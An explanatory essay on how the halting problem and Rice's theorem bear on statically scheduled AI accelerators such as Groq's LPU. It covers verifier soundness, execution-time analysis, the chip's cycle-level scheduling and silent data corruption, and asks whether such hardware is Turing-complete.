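# Decidability and Predictability of Programs on Statically Scheduled AI Accelerators

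## What do the halting problem and Rice's theorem say?

A statically scheduled AI accelerator is a chip that runs a fixed list of arithmetic operations in an order and at times that a compiler sets in advance. A compiler is a program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. One example of such a chip is the Language Processing Unit (LPU), made by Groq. Groq's *What is a Language Processing Unit?* says that every step of the chip's execution is predictable to the clock cycle, the hardware's smallest unit of time. NVIDIA also claims deterministic execution for its Groq 3 LPU, part of the Vera Rubin platform, with the compiler controlling computation, memory and communication.

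Rice's theorem and the undecidability of the halting problem limit what anyone can predict about programs in general. Both results concern machines that can run any program. According to one argument, they therefore don't apply to a chip that cannot run arbitrary programs, so anyone who has the program can know in advance how the chip will behave.

The programmer George Hotz made the first half of this argument in *A Correction on my AI chip thoughts* (geohot, 2021). He wrote that "Rice's theorem doesn't apply here", referring to deep learning, because exactly the same operations run every time and only the data change. The security firm Zellic made a narrower point about memory in a blog post on Groq's chips. No procedure can predict, for every program in a general-purpose language, which data it will need next, but a compiler can do so when it has the whole computation in advance. Both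 remarks are about which operations run and when, whereas the larger claim is about the program's output. Whether that claim follows depends on exactly what the two theorems state and which programs they cover.

### Machines and programs

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a person could follow without judgement to get from an input to an output. Turing (1936) made this idea exact in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal conditions and an endless tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time. Its current condition and the scanned symbol determine its next move, in which it can write or erase a symbol, shift one square left or right, and change its condition.

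Turing then described a universal machine, which takes a coded description of another machine on its tape and computes whatever that machine would compute. A programming language or device is Turing-complete if it can likewise run any algorithm, given unlimited memory and time.

Programs in such languages owe their power largely to branches and loops. A branch is a point where a computed value determines which instruction comes next. A loop is code that runs repeatedly, often until some computed condition holds. A straight-line program is a finite list of operations, executed once each, in order, with no branches or loops. A neural network is essentially a long arithmetic formula. It multiplies its input numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sums, and repeats this through several layers. Training on examples sets the weights.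 Evaluating such a network once usually requires no branches on the data, so a compiler can write the evaluation out as a straight-line program.

A yes-or-no question about a class of programs is decidable if a single algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every program in the class.

### A program that does the opposite

The halting problem is the problem of determining whether a given program *p*, run on a given input *x*, ever stops. If *p* does stop, running it will eventually show this. But if it never stops, no amount of waiting can confirm that, as *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) points out. The following argument shows that no tool can settle the question in every case by inspecting the code, either.

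Suppose that somebody has written a halting-tester *H*. Given any *p* and *x*, it always finishes, and it answers "yes" if *p* halts on *x* and "no" if it does not. A program is a piece of text, so one program can serve as the input to another, or to itself. Now write a program *D* that does the following with an input *p*:

1. Run *H* to find out whether *p* halts when its input is *p* itself.
2. If the answer is "yes", go into an endless loop.
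3. If the answer is "no", stop.

*D* is an ordinary program made by adding one branch and one loop to *H*. When *D* runs on its own text, it loops forever if *H* reports that *D* halts on *D*, and stops at once if *H* reports that it does not. Either way *H* is wrong, which contradicts the assumption that it is always correct. The argument assumes nothing else about *H*, so no halting-tester exists.

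If *D* is built from any real tool that always gives an answer, a human reader can work out what *D* does from the tool's answer. A second tool might well get this *D* right, but it would fail on the program built from that second tool in the same way.

Strachey (1965) published this proof in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. Turing had told him a proof in 1953, but he had forgotten it. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) explains why textbooks are not quite right when they credit the result, as they usually do, to Turing's 1936 paper. Turing's paper never uses the word "halt", and its machines are meant to run forever, printing the digits of a number. Turing first proved that no machine can tell, for every machine, whether it will go on to print infinitely many digits. He supposed that such a tester existed and used it to build a machine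 that works through the list of all endlessly printing machines, copying the first digit of the first, the second digit of the second, and so on. Eventually this machine reaches itself on the list. There it has to copy a digit that it has not yet produced, so it gets stuck, which contradicts its construction.

Turing derived from this that no machine can tell whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a given symbol. Hamkins and Nenu regard this printing problem as almost identical to the halting problem, because if a program prints a special symbol exactly when it would stop, asking whether it prints that symbol is the same as asking whether it halts. They find the self-referential argument in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook and the name "halting problem" in Martin Davis's 1958 textbook, and they think it reasonable to credit Turing with that qualification.

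*D* branches on a computed answer, and one of the branches leads into an endless loop, so *D* cannot be written as a straight-line program. Straight-line programs always halt, so a halting tester for them needs only a single line of code that answers yes. The first half of the claim about accelerators is therefore sound as far as halting goes. But people who want to predict an AI system usually want to know what it will produce, rather than whether it will finish.

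### From halting to everything else a program computes

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the analysis from halting to program behaviour in general. His theorem covers semantic properties, which depend only on what output, if any, a program gives for each input. Examples are "returns 0 on every input" and "gives the same outputs as this reference program". If two programs compute the same function, they either both have a given semantic property or both lack it, even if their code is very different. A syntactic property depends on the program's text, such as whether it contains an if-then-else statement or has fewer than ten thousand characters. A simple tool can check properties like these by reading the code.

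In its modern form the theorem runs as follows. Let *S* be a set of programs in a Turing-complete language, and suppose two things about it:

- *S* is non-trivial: at least one program belongs to it and at least one does not.
- *S* is semantic: if two programs give the same output on every input, and fail to give any output on the same inputs, then both belong to *S* or neither does.

Then no algorithm decides, for every program, whether it belongs to *S*.

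Rice stated his theorem for sets of whole numbers that programs can list. Textbooks now state it for functions, but the content is much the same. Rice concluded that there is no general method for getting any information about a set from the program that lists it.

The proof turns a tester for any such property into a tester for halting. For example, suppose a tool could always correctly determine whether a program doubles its input, and we want to know whether some program *a* halts on some input *i*. We write a new program *t* that takes a number *n*, runs *a* on *i*, discards the result, and then returns 2*n*. If *a* halts on *i*, then *t* is a doubling program. If *a* does not halt on *i*, then *t* never reaches the doubling step and returns nothing for any *n*. We can therefore find out whether *a* halts on *i* by applying the tool to *t*, and nobody has to run *t*.

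The argument for doubling works for any non-trivial semantic set *S*. Suppose *S* has a tester. Let *never* be a program that loops forever on every input, and assume it lies outside *S*. (If it lies inside, we can use the complement of *S* instead, since reversing the tester's answers gives a tester for the complement.) Since *S* is non-trivial, it contains some program *b*. Given a program *a* and an input *i*, let *t* be the program that runs *a* on *i*, discards the result, and then behaves like *b*. If *a* halts on *i*, then *t* computes the same function as *b*, so it belongs to *S*. Otherwise, *t* computes the same function as *never*, so it lies outside *S*. A tester for *S* would therefore solve the halting problem for every *a* and *i*, which no algorithm can do.

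Some questions are about how a program runs, rather than its text or the function it computes. One example is whether a program halts on a given input within five steps. Two programs can compute the same function, one in four steps and the other in four thousand, so this property is not semantic and Rice's theorem does not apply. Running the program for five steps answers the question. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), a paper on AI agents, similarly notes that a step-limited test for programs equivalent to a dangerous one is decidable because it is not about behaviour, and that it misses equivalents too slow to finish within the limit.

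Predictability to the clock cycle also concerns the run. An engineer can know that a certain multiplication will happen at cycle 40,000 without knowing what the product will be for an input she has not tried, or whether any input leads to an unwanted answer. As geohot observes, only the data change from run to run. This is a good reason to trust the schedule, but semantic properties are about the data.

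Eliminating endless loops is not enough by itself to escape the theorem. Rice showed that his result still holds for functions that give an answer for every input, and even for the narrower class of primitive recursive functions, so a language in which every program halts can still have undecidable questions. The semantic properties of a straight-line program on fixed-size inputs are decidable because it has finitely many possible inputs, and one could in principle try them all. For two eight-bit numbers, that means 65,536 runs. Decidability alone does not establish how much computation this takes in general.

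### Every program and this program

The theorems rule out a single procedure that works for all programs, but they allow proofs about particular programs. For example, a program whose only instruction is "return 0" plainly halts and returns 0. Rice acknowledged this in 1953: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." The original poster in the forum thread *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* overlooks this, arguing that one agent could never reliably establish anything of interest about another from its source code. Commenters respond with the "return 0" example, and one adds that the argument proves too much, since it would mean that nobody can show any property of any program.

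Strictly speaking, the word "undecidable" does not apply to a single program with a single input. Either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" correctly answers whether that program halts on that input, although we may not know which one does.

Sometimes we do not know what even a short program will do. Hamkins and Nenu describe one that searches for twin primes, which are pairs of prime numbers that differ by two, and prints a digit each time it finds another pair. Whether it will print infinitely many digits is an open problem in number theory, but neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's rules out an answer.

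It also matters whether "this program" comes with one input or with all of them. Davis's version of the halting problem concerned a single fixed machine, started in different states. If that machine is universal, the problem is as hard as the general one, as Hamkins and Nenu note, because any program can be part of its input. An interpreter, which is a program that executes other programs, is a familiar example. Its author can prove a good deal about it, but no algorithm can determine, for every input, whether even this one interpreter will finish.

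Both theorems also assume unlimited memory and time. A program that runs forever may return to an exact earlier state, and a tool that records past states can detect this. Hamkins and Nenu observe that the hard cases are the runs that go on forever without repeating a state. To keep reaching new states, such a run needs unlimited memory, which no physical machine has, whatever its instruction set.

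### Verifiers that err on one side

A verifier is a tool that certifies programs as having some property. It is sound if it never certifies a program that lacks the property, and complete if it certifies every program that has it. By Rice's theorem, no verifier that always finishes can be both for a non-trivial semantic property of programs in a Turing-complete language, since it would decide the property. People who write tools for checking software have worked within this limit for decades, mostly by giving up soundness or completeness. Either one alone is easy to get and may be worthless, since a tool that certifies nothing is sound and a tool that certifies everything is complete. The hard part is building a sound verifier that still certifies most of the programs people actually write that have the property.

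A sound tool can reject a good program. Suppose a tool must check that "return 1/(*x*·*x* + 1)" gives an answer for every whole number *x* from −5 to 5, which it does unless the divisor can be zero. If the tool tracks only the range in which each value lies, it calculates that *x*·*x* is between −25 and 25, and that the divisor is therefore between −24 and 26. That range includes zero, so the tool refuses to certify the program. The divisor is actually always at least 1, because a number times itself cannot be negative, but the tool does not record that both factors are the same number. It has over-approximated the program's behavior, allowing for everything the program might do and some things it cannot do. A certificate from such a tool is reliable, but a refusal is only weak evidence that the program is faulty.

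Type systems work on the same principle. A type system is a set of rules that a compiler uses to check, before a program runs, that each operation will receive data of the right kind. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a paper on the case for formal verification, gives the example of a function that applies its argument to itself, and concludes that the type systems in practical use are sound but not complete. The proof assistant Rocq, formerly Coq, applies the principle to halting. Halting is a semantic property that no general method can decide, so Rocq checks a stricter syntactic rule instead. It accepts a recursive definition, one that refers to itself, only if the definition's written form follows this rule. Every definition that follows the rule halts, but Rocq also rejects some definitions that would have halted.

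A tool that runs a program on many inputs and reports an error only when it sees a wrong output errs in the other direction. As a verifier, it is complete because it never rejects a correct program, but unsound because it may not try the inputs that cause wrong outputs. *Software is infrastructure* uses the term "soundy" for tools between these two extremes. They over-approximate in general but make a few specific, well-defined exceptions, where they may miss errors. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the software is for.

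## How does a statically scheduled accelerator run a program?

Engineers also over-approximate when they have to guarantee how long a program will take. The software in an airbag controller must meet its deadline on every run, so its engineers need an upper limit on its running time that holds for every input. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem* (Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, 2008) surveys the tools that calculate such limits. No tool can do this for arbitrary programs, because it would also solve the halting problem. Programmers of real-time systems therefore write only code that is sure to stop, with a maximum number of repetitions for each loop. Even then the limit is hard to calculate, mainly because of how ordinary processors work.

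### Why running times vary on ordinary processors

Most processors keep copies of recently used data in a cache, a small memory close to the arithmetic circuits. A read takes a few clock cycles if the data are in the cache and far longer if they have to come from main memory, so its duration depends on what the processor did earlier. Processors also predict which way a branch will go and start work on the instructions there. A wrong prediction adds time because the processor has to undo that work. Where several cores share a memory, a circuit called an arbiter makes some requests wait while others go through. According to Wilhelm and colleagues, the duration of a single instruction can vary by several orders of magnitude with the state of the processor.

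Assuming the worst at every step, such as a cache miss on every read, can give a limit on running time that is too low. On the Motorola ColdFire 5307 processor, finding an instruction in the cache could make the whole program slower. The quick read gave the processor time to fetch instructions from the wrong side of a branch, and these pushed useful contents out of the cache. A slow read would have prevented this. An analysis tool for such a processor may have to follow many possible states at once.

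Static tools trace the paths a program might take, combine them with a model of the hardware, and calculate a limit on its running time that is never below the true worst case but may be well above it. When Wilhelm and colleagues wrote, most of industry instead ran the program many times and noted the longest time, which generally underestimates the worst case. Shared hardware makes the worst case harder to estimate. *Towards Predictable Real-Time Performance on Multi-Core Platforms* (2016) cites an experiment on a four-core processor in which competition for a shared cache lengthened a task's response time by up to 40%. Researchers are still working on better limits for shared caches, for instance in *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (2025).

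In one easy case from the survey, which matters for neural networks, a straight-line program starts with known cache contents, and an ordinary simulator can work out which instructions the cache will hold at each point. So some of the predictability that Groq advertises comes from the program rather than the chip. On ordinary hardware, though, people rarely know a program's exact starting state or what other programs will do to the shared memory while it runs. Groq's designers left out the components that cause this uncertainty.

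### Scheduling a single chip

*Think Fast* (Abts, Ross and colleagues, 2020) describes the Tensor Streaming Processor (TSP), the first generation of the chip that Groq now calls the LPU. The TSP has no caches or arbiters, and its published instruction list has no branch instruction, so there are no branches to predict. It has 220 mebibytes of on-chip memory, and every read takes a fixed time.

The TSP groups its circuits by function into vertical strips called slices, whereas a conventional multi-core chip repeats the same general-purpose core many times. Each slice does only one type of work, such as storing data, multiplying matrices, doing arithmetic on vectors, or rearranging data. A slice is a stack of 20 tiles, and each tile handles 16 one-byte numbers, so one instruction can process a vector of 320 numbers. Instructions enter a slice at the bottom and move up one tile per cycle. Data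 travel sideways across the chip on 64 streams, 32 eastward and 32 westward, and advance one register per cycle.

An operation takes place where an instruction and its data cross, and nothing holds the data there. A timing error on this chip therefore makes the result wrong as well as late. If the instruction arrived a cycle late, its operands would already have moved on, and the slice would process whatever had taken their place.

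The compiler has to arrange all these crossings. The chip takes its instructions from 144 queues, and the compiler works out what each queue will do on every cycle. To delay an instruction, it inserts a no-op (NOP), which does nothing for a stated number of cycles. Abts and colleagues think the NOP is probably the chip's most common instruction. The compiler also schedules instruction fetches, because a queue that ran empty would no longer match the schedule.

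To give the queues a common starting point, 143 of them stop at an instruction called Sync when a program begins. The remaining queue then issues a Notify, which releases them all together. This barrier takes 35 cycles. It is only required once after a reset, but Groq's programs each begin with one. After that, the slices pass data to each other without any further signals, because each instruction already has its place in the schedule.

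Some accelerators save work by exploiting zeros in the data, which can make running time depend on the values. The TSP's designers also gave up this possible gain in speed, so its running time and power use stay the same whatever the values.

### A vector addition, cycle by cycle

The compiler uses a simple formula for the time an instruction takes to deliver its result to the slice that needs it:

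*T* = *N* + *d*_func + δ(*j*, *i*)

Here *N* is the number of tiles in the slice, *d*_func is the number of cycles the operation itself needs, and δ(*j*, *i*) is the number of cycles data take to travel from register *i*, where the result appears, to register *j*, where the next slice picks it up. Data move one register per cycle, so δ can be computed with a single subtraction, as *The Groq Software-defined Scale-out Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor* (Abts, Kim and colleagues, 2022) notes.

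Suppose a program adds two vectors *X* and *Y*, of 320 numbers each, and stores the sum *Z*. This takes four instructions: two reads, an addition and a write. *N* is 20, as on the real chip, but the other numbers in this example are invented. A read takes 5 cycles and an addition takes 4. *X* is 10 registers away from the adder, *Y* is 14 away, and the result travels 12 registers to the memory slice for *Z*. By the formula, all of *X* reaches the adder after 20 + 5 + 10 = 35 cycles, and all of *Y* after 20 + 5 + 14 = 39. To make them arrive together, the compiler must schedule the read of *Y* four cycles before the read of *X*.

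The addition doesn't have to wait for the whole vectors. The 20 in the formula is the time an instruction takes to climb its slice, and the first 16 numbers come from the bottom tile. If the read of *Y* starts at cycle 0 and the read of *X* at cycle 4, the first numbers of both reach the adder at cycle 19. The addition can start then and climb its own slice as the rest arrive. Its first results reach the memory slice for *Z* after another 4 + 12 = 16 cycles, at cycle 35, and the last ones by cycle 55. The four queues therefore contain the following:

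| Queue | Instructions after the barrier |
|---|---|
| Memory slice holding *Y* | Read *Y* |
| Memory slice holding *X* | NOP(4), Read *X* |
| Vector arithmetic | NOP(19), Add |
| Memory slice for *Z* | NOP(35), Write *Z* |

(The real compiler also allows for instructions that need their operands a few cycles after starting.) This calculation doesn't use the values in *X* and *Y*, so every pair of vectors takes the same time.

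Whole networks run the same way. Abts and colleagues compiled ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and the chip processed images one at a time in under 49 microseconds each, or 20,400 a second. They report 240 microseconds for Intel's Goya, a competing chip. ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 are deeper versions that repeat some of the same layers, so the team could use ResNet-50's layer times to project speeds of 14,300 and 10,700 images a second, respectively.

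For some uses, a fixed running time matters as much as a short one. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Researchers accelerate fusion research with Argonne’s Groq AI platform* describes a project to control the plasma in a fusion reactor with neural networks. The network has one millisecond to make its prediction and send it to the control systems. Kyle Felker, who leads the deep learning work, chose Groq's chip partly to avoid irregular delays, which he says range from 50 microseconds to several milliseconds on other processors.

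### Keeping hundreds of clocks in step

Large models do not fit into the memory of one TSP. *A Software-defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-scale Machine Learning* (Abts, Kimmell et al., 2022) presents a design that links up to 10,440 TSPs. Each chip has its own clock, and no two clocks run at exactly the same speed. Message delays between chips also vary. The paper reports delays of 209 to 228 cycles, with averages of 216 to 217, over 100,000 trials on seven links inside an eight-chip server. The system has to keep correcting the chips, because they would otherwise soon drift out of sync.

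Each chip has a counter that restarts every 252 cycles. In each linked pair, one chip, the parent, regularly sends its count to the other, the child. The child adds the link's average delay to the count it receives and adjusts its own counter toward the sum. The two counters soon almost match, and the remaining error depends on how much the link's delay varies. A tree of such pairs gives all the chips a common time.

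This common time lets the chips start a program together. Each time its counter restarts, a waiting child chip checks whether a message has arrived from its parent. The parent sends the message exactly when its own counter restarts, and both chips begin work at a later restart. The message takes about 217 cycles to arrive, which is less than the counter's period of 252 cycles, so each level of the tree adds one period to the start time.

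The clocks drift apart again during a long computation. Each chip therefore has a second counter, which runs without corrections from the chip's parent. The difference between the two counters shows how far the chip has drifted since the last realignment. The compiler chooses points at which every chip pauses for a planned number of cycles, plus or minus its own drift. If the planned pause is 100 cycles, a chip that has run three cycles fast will pause for 103. Deterministic timing here means that each event keeps its place in a shared schedule, though the number of ticks on any one chip's clock can vary slightly.

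The compiler also schedules the links between chips. In an ordinary network, two senders may need the same link at the same time, and the hardware has to delay one or reroute its data. Groq's compiler finds such collisions beforehand and gives every vector a route and a time. A chip does not have to request the data it needs, because the sender's program already includes an instruction to send it. This works only if the compiler can determine in advance which chip will need which data. Abts and colleagues say that it can for most of the workloads they have in mind.

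Abts and colleagues also compared the compiler's predictions with measured running times by running BERT-Large, a language model, 24,240 times on four chips. Of these runs, 99% finished within 1,225 microseconds, and all finished within 1,300. In most cases the compiler's estimate was within 2% of the measured time, and the results were similar for the smaller BERT-Base on a single chip. Abts and colleagues attribute the differences to the transfer of inputs and outputs over PCIe, which connects the chips to the host. The host is the ordinary computer that loads programs and data onto an accelerator and starts them. Their explanation is plausible because the host does not follow the chips' schedule, but the test timed the transfers and the computation together, so it can't confirm that the chips themselves kept to the exact cycle. Two percent of 1,225 microseconds is about 22,000 cycles at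 the chip's 900 megahertz, so the prediction is very good for someone waiting for an answer but much coarser than the schedule on the chip.

### Fitting variable work into a fixed schedule

A compiler can write a complete schedule only if the input size is fixed in advance, but texts vary in length. The simplest remedy is padding: the program is compiled for the longest permitted input, and shorter inputs are filled up with blanks that don't affect the result. Every run then takes as long as the worst case. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or word fragments. If the program allows for 2,048 tokens and a text has only 200, about 90% of the positions are blank. Another remedy is to compile several programs, say for 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and run the smallest one that fits. This wastes less work, but the running time then depends on the length of the input, and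 the host has to choose a program before each run.

Slides from a workshop by Groq (2024) describe what the company's compiler and host software do. Developers compile a model for a particular batch size (the number of inputs processed together) and number of chips. If either changes, the compiler may divide the work differently. The compiler produces a file containing the instructions, the weights and a description of the inputs and outputs. Software on the host reads this file, loads the program onto the chips and starts it. The models on offer included "Llama-2 7B/2048", a version of Meta's Llama 2, where 2048 is presumably the maximum number of tokens.

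In text generation, a language model produces one token per forward pass (one evaluation of the network from input to output) and adds it to the next input, so the context grows with every pass. Padding or a set of programs for different lengths can handle this growth. But the schedule doesn't determine how many passes an answer will need, because the model ends the answer by producing a special token. The host can run this decoding loop by restarting a compiled program until the special token appears or the answer reaches a maximum length. Each pass of a padded program takes a fixed time on the chip, but the schedule only provides an upper limit for the whole answer, which is the time per pass multiplied by the maximum number of passes, plus any time the host takes between passes.

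A mixture of experts is harder to schedule. In this type of model, a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The router's choice depends on values it computes during the run. If the experts are on different chips, the compiler can't determine in advance which chip will need a token's data, and Groq's scheduled network between chips depends on this information.

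There are several ways around this, each with a drawback. The program can run every expert on every token and multiply the unwanted results by zero. If the network uses two experts out of eight, this takes four times the necessary expert computation. The program can instead reserve a fixed number of places for each expert, but then some places stay empty, and when the router sends too many tokens to one expert, some don't fit. The host can also read the router's output and start a program for the selected experts, but then data must cross the slower and less regular PCIe connection in the middle of a forward pass.

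If all the experts fit into one chip's memory, a program might in principle use the TSP's Gather instruction instead. Gather reads from addresses supplied as data, so it could fetch the chosen expert's weights at a fixed time, whichever expert was chosen.

### Hardware faults

All these schedules depend on the circuits working, but radiation or wear can flip a bit in memory or on its way across the chip. The TSP stores 9 check bits with every 128 bits of data. The slice that produces the data calculates the check bits, and the slice that receives the data tests them before using it. The TSP can then correct any single wrong bit automatically and detect any two wrong bits.

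Groq's links between chips carry enough extra information for the receiver to repair simple errors itself. Ordinary links resend damaged messages, which would upset the schedule. If the damage is too great to repair, the system's software runs the whole computation again, so the answer comes later than the compiler predicted. If the error comes back, somebody has to replace a cable, a card or a power supply, which delays the answer further.

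The check bits protect data in memory or on a stream, but they don't protect the arithmetic. If a defective multiplier computes a wrong product from correct operands, its slice calculates check bits that match the wrong product, and the next slice detects no error. This is an example of silent data corruption, in which hardware gives a wrong result without any error signal.

In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what such errors look like. They simulated a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) at the level of its logic gates, permanently set single points in the circuit to 0 or 1, and ran 63 small test programs. They found about 25,000 cases of silent corruption and 28,000 in which the hardware reported an error or the program hung. Software often screens for corruption by looking for infinities and "not a number", the code for an invalid result.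 Only 1.01% of the corrupted values were either of these. About half were zeros, and the rest looked like ordinary numbers.

These were artificial faults, but operators of large systems also see real ones. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini team estimated silent corruption could affect training every one to two weeks. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) measured AI accelerators known to be defective by adding checks to thousands of training jobs. The median was 916,000 incorrect outputs per billion chip-hours of checking, or about one every 1,100 hours. A chip that fails this rarely could easily pass a short test. Meta (2025) adds that some faults in its AI hardware appear only under certain conditions, depending on factors such as workload, temperature and clock frequency.

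*TrainSDC* reports that some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting harm, and that the size of the initial error poorly predicts which will happen. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, looked for suspicious updates while training models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. When they found one, they recomputed the latest training step, which effectively limited the damage.

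None of these works gives an error rate for Groq's chips. But a fixed schedule does not prevent a multiplier from failing, and a TSP with a faulty multiplier would still deliver the wrong product on the cycle the compiler predicted.

Even on perfect hardware, a schedule determines when a result will arrive but not its value. In the vector addition, the compiler could calculate that the last part of *Z* would reach its memory slice by cycle 55 without the values of *X* and *Y*, but finding the contents of *Z* requires adding the two vectors.

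## Is such hardware really not Turing-complete?

Groq has described its chip in two ways that seem to conflict. Groq's *Determinism and the Tensor Streaming Processor* says the chip has "no control flows" and runs "a predetermined script". But the company's post *World, Meet Groq* calls the chip a "general-purpose, Turing-complete, compute architecture", without giving an argument. A device that could only follow predetermined scripts would not be Turing-complete, because many algorithms need a number of steps that depends on the data.

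Both statements can be true if they are about different things. The answer differs depending on whether the question is what the chip's instruction set (the full range of operations its circuits can carry out) allows, what the compiler's programs do, or what the chip can do together with its host.

### The instruction set

On many ordinary processors, a branch takes two instructions. A comparison records its outcome in a status flag, a single bit inside the processor. A conditional jump reads the flag and either goes on to the next instruction or moves to another place in the program. The TSP seems to have neither status flags nor a conditional jump. Abts and colleagues list about thirty kinds of instruction in their 2020 paper, none of which is a conditional jump, and the vector arithmetic circuits set no status flags.

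The closest thing to a loop is Repeat, which runs the previous instruction *n* more times at fixed intervals. The number *n* is part of the instruction, so computed values cannot change it, and the compiler could write out *n* copies instead.

A program can still make choices without branching, by computing both alternatives and keeping one. Suppose it should return *a* if a whole number *x* is positive, and *b* otherwise. It can compute *m* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1), which is 1 if *x* is positive and 0 if not, and then return *m*·*a* + (1 − *m*)·*b*. It performs the same operations in both cases. The TSP has a single instruction for max(0, *x*), called ReLU, because neural networks use this function often.

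Gather lets the data determine which number the chip reads, and Scatter lets the data determine where the chip writes a number. Neither lets the data determine which instruction comes next.

Ifetch, the instruction that fetches other instructions, may blur this distinction. It refills a queue with 640 bytes of instructions, which can arrive on a stream as ordinary data do. The compiler stores these instructions in reserved slices of the on-chip memory that also holds the weights. Abts and colleagues describe this reservation as a compiler policy and mention no hardware barrier between instructions and data.

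This suggests that a program could use Gather to put one of several stored blocks of instructions on the stream, depending on a computed address, which would work like a conditional jump. A program might also compute new instructions and then fetch them. Both are inferences from the published description, which does not discuss programs that write their own instructions, and some undocumented detail of the hardware could rule them out. The 144 queues would also have to stay in step, for instance by having all the alternative blocks take the same time. The instruction set may therefore be Turing-complete on its own, apart from the limit on memory, but the paper doesn't establish this.

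The file of a program that writes its own instructions does not contain all the instructions that will run, so anyone checking programs in advance would need to know whether this can happen. A fairly simple rule could exclude such programs. An ordinary Write instruction contains its address, so a checker can determine whether it would overwrite the reserved slices. Scatter takes its addresses from the data, so the checker would reject every program that uses it. The checker would also require each Ifetch to take its text from a plain read of the reserved slices, and would apply the same caution to data arriving from other chips. Like Rocq's rule for recursive definitions, this check would be sound but incomplete, because many of the rejected programs would only scatter harmless data.

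### The compiled program

According to Groq's description, its compiler does not produce programs of this kind. Groq could not promise exact running times if its programs contained loops whose length depended on the data. The compiler's output amounts to 144 finite lists of instructions, with every instruction scheduled at a fixed time. Merging these lists in order of time would give one straight-line program.

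A straight-line program accepts inputs of only one size. It can compute any function of those inputs if it is long enough, but it cannot run longer when an input needs more steps. For example, suppose we want to count how many steps a number takes to reach 1 under the rule "halve the number if it is even; otherwise triple it and add one". 26 takes 10 steps, but 27 takes 111. A straight-line program with 100 rounds of the rule would give the right answer for 26 but run out of rounds for 27. With 127 rounds, it would work for every starting number up to 255. No fixed number of rounds is enough for all whole numbers, but an ordinary program can use a short loop to handle every number that does reach 1.

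### The chip with its host

The host can supply the missing loop. After each run, it can read the chip's output and use it to decide whether to run the program again.

With this help, a single straight-line program is enough to imitate any Turing machine whose tape fits into the memory. Suppose the chip's memory holds the tape, the position of the scanned square, a number for the machine's current condition, and a table of the machine's rules. The program carries out one step of the machine:

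1. Gather the symbol at the scanned position.
2. Calculate a row number from this symbol and the current condition.
3. Gather that row of the table, which contains the symbol to write, the direction to move and the new condition.
4. Scatter the new symbol to the scanned position, then update the position and the condition.

These operations are the same at every step, whatever the machine is computing. After each run, the host reads the condition and restarts the program unless the condition means "stop". A different table gives a different Turing machine, and the table can be that of Turing's universal machine. If the tape outgrows the chip, the host can keep the unused parts on its own disks. This method is too slow for practical use, but it shows that the host needs to contribute only one loop and one test.

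So a compiled program can follow a fixed sequence of instructions even though the chip and host together can run any algorithm, within the limits of their memory. This would reconcile Groq's two statements, although the company may only have meant that its chip is useful for more than neural networks.

Including the host also makes Rice's theorem apply again. A tool that could fully analyze every straight-line program on the chip still could not determine, for every host program, what the host and chip would produce together. People can still prove properties of particular host programs, especially those that restart the chip only a limited number of times.

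Ordinary AI software already divides the work this way, for instance when the host runs a language model's decoding loop. *Podracer architectures for scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a similar arrangement for Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), where the host also compiles the programs.

### Other accelerators

Google's first TPU, which the company has used in its data centres since 2015, depends on its host even more than Groq's chip does. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) explains that the host sends the chip its instructions over PCIe, instead of the chip fetching them itself, which made the hardware simpler to design and debug. The chip has only about a dozen instructions, such as multiplying matrices, applying a simple function to the results, and halting. The paper names no branch instruction,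 and the control circuits take up 2% of the chip. The host could in principle do the branching by waiting for one result before choosing the next instruction. In practice, the TPU runs most models from input to output without the host intervening in this way.

Even without branches, the first TPU lacks a cycle-by-cycle schedule, because its matrix unit waits whenever the weights or inputs it needs have not arrived. Jouppi and colleagues still call its execution deterministic because it has no caches or other features that make running times vary on ordinary processors.

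Google added control circuits to the next two generations, TPUv2 and TPUv3. These chips were meant for training as well as for running finished models, and researchers keep changing their training methods. *Google's Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil et al., 2020) describes a "scalar unit" that fetches and decodes the instructions and has its own registers, memory and arithmetic circuits, much like a small conventional processor. The slides do not list the individual instructions, but Jouppi said in a later talk that the team started from a typical vector processor and added matrix operations. Processors of that type can branch. The compiler still schedules the work inside a core, though the core may have to wait for data from elsewhere.

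GPUs go further in the same direction because their programs can contain loops and branches on computed values, which makes a GPU as close to Turing-complete as a laptop. But if a network's forward pass runs the same operations every time, it is equivalent to a straight-line program on a GPU too. Timing is harder to predict on a GPU, but a proof about the network's outputs that relies only on the absence of branches does not need a special chip, provided it allows for any differences in rounding.

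At the other extreme, the HC1 chip from the Canadian startup Taalas can run only one model, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. Its circuits contain the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. Taalas announced the chip in February 2026, according to Willison's *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (2026). In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic writes for Taalas that users can still change how much text the model takes into account and fine-tune it with adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. He says that turning a new model into a chip takes two months. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* reported in August 2026 that the chipmaker AMD was buying the company.

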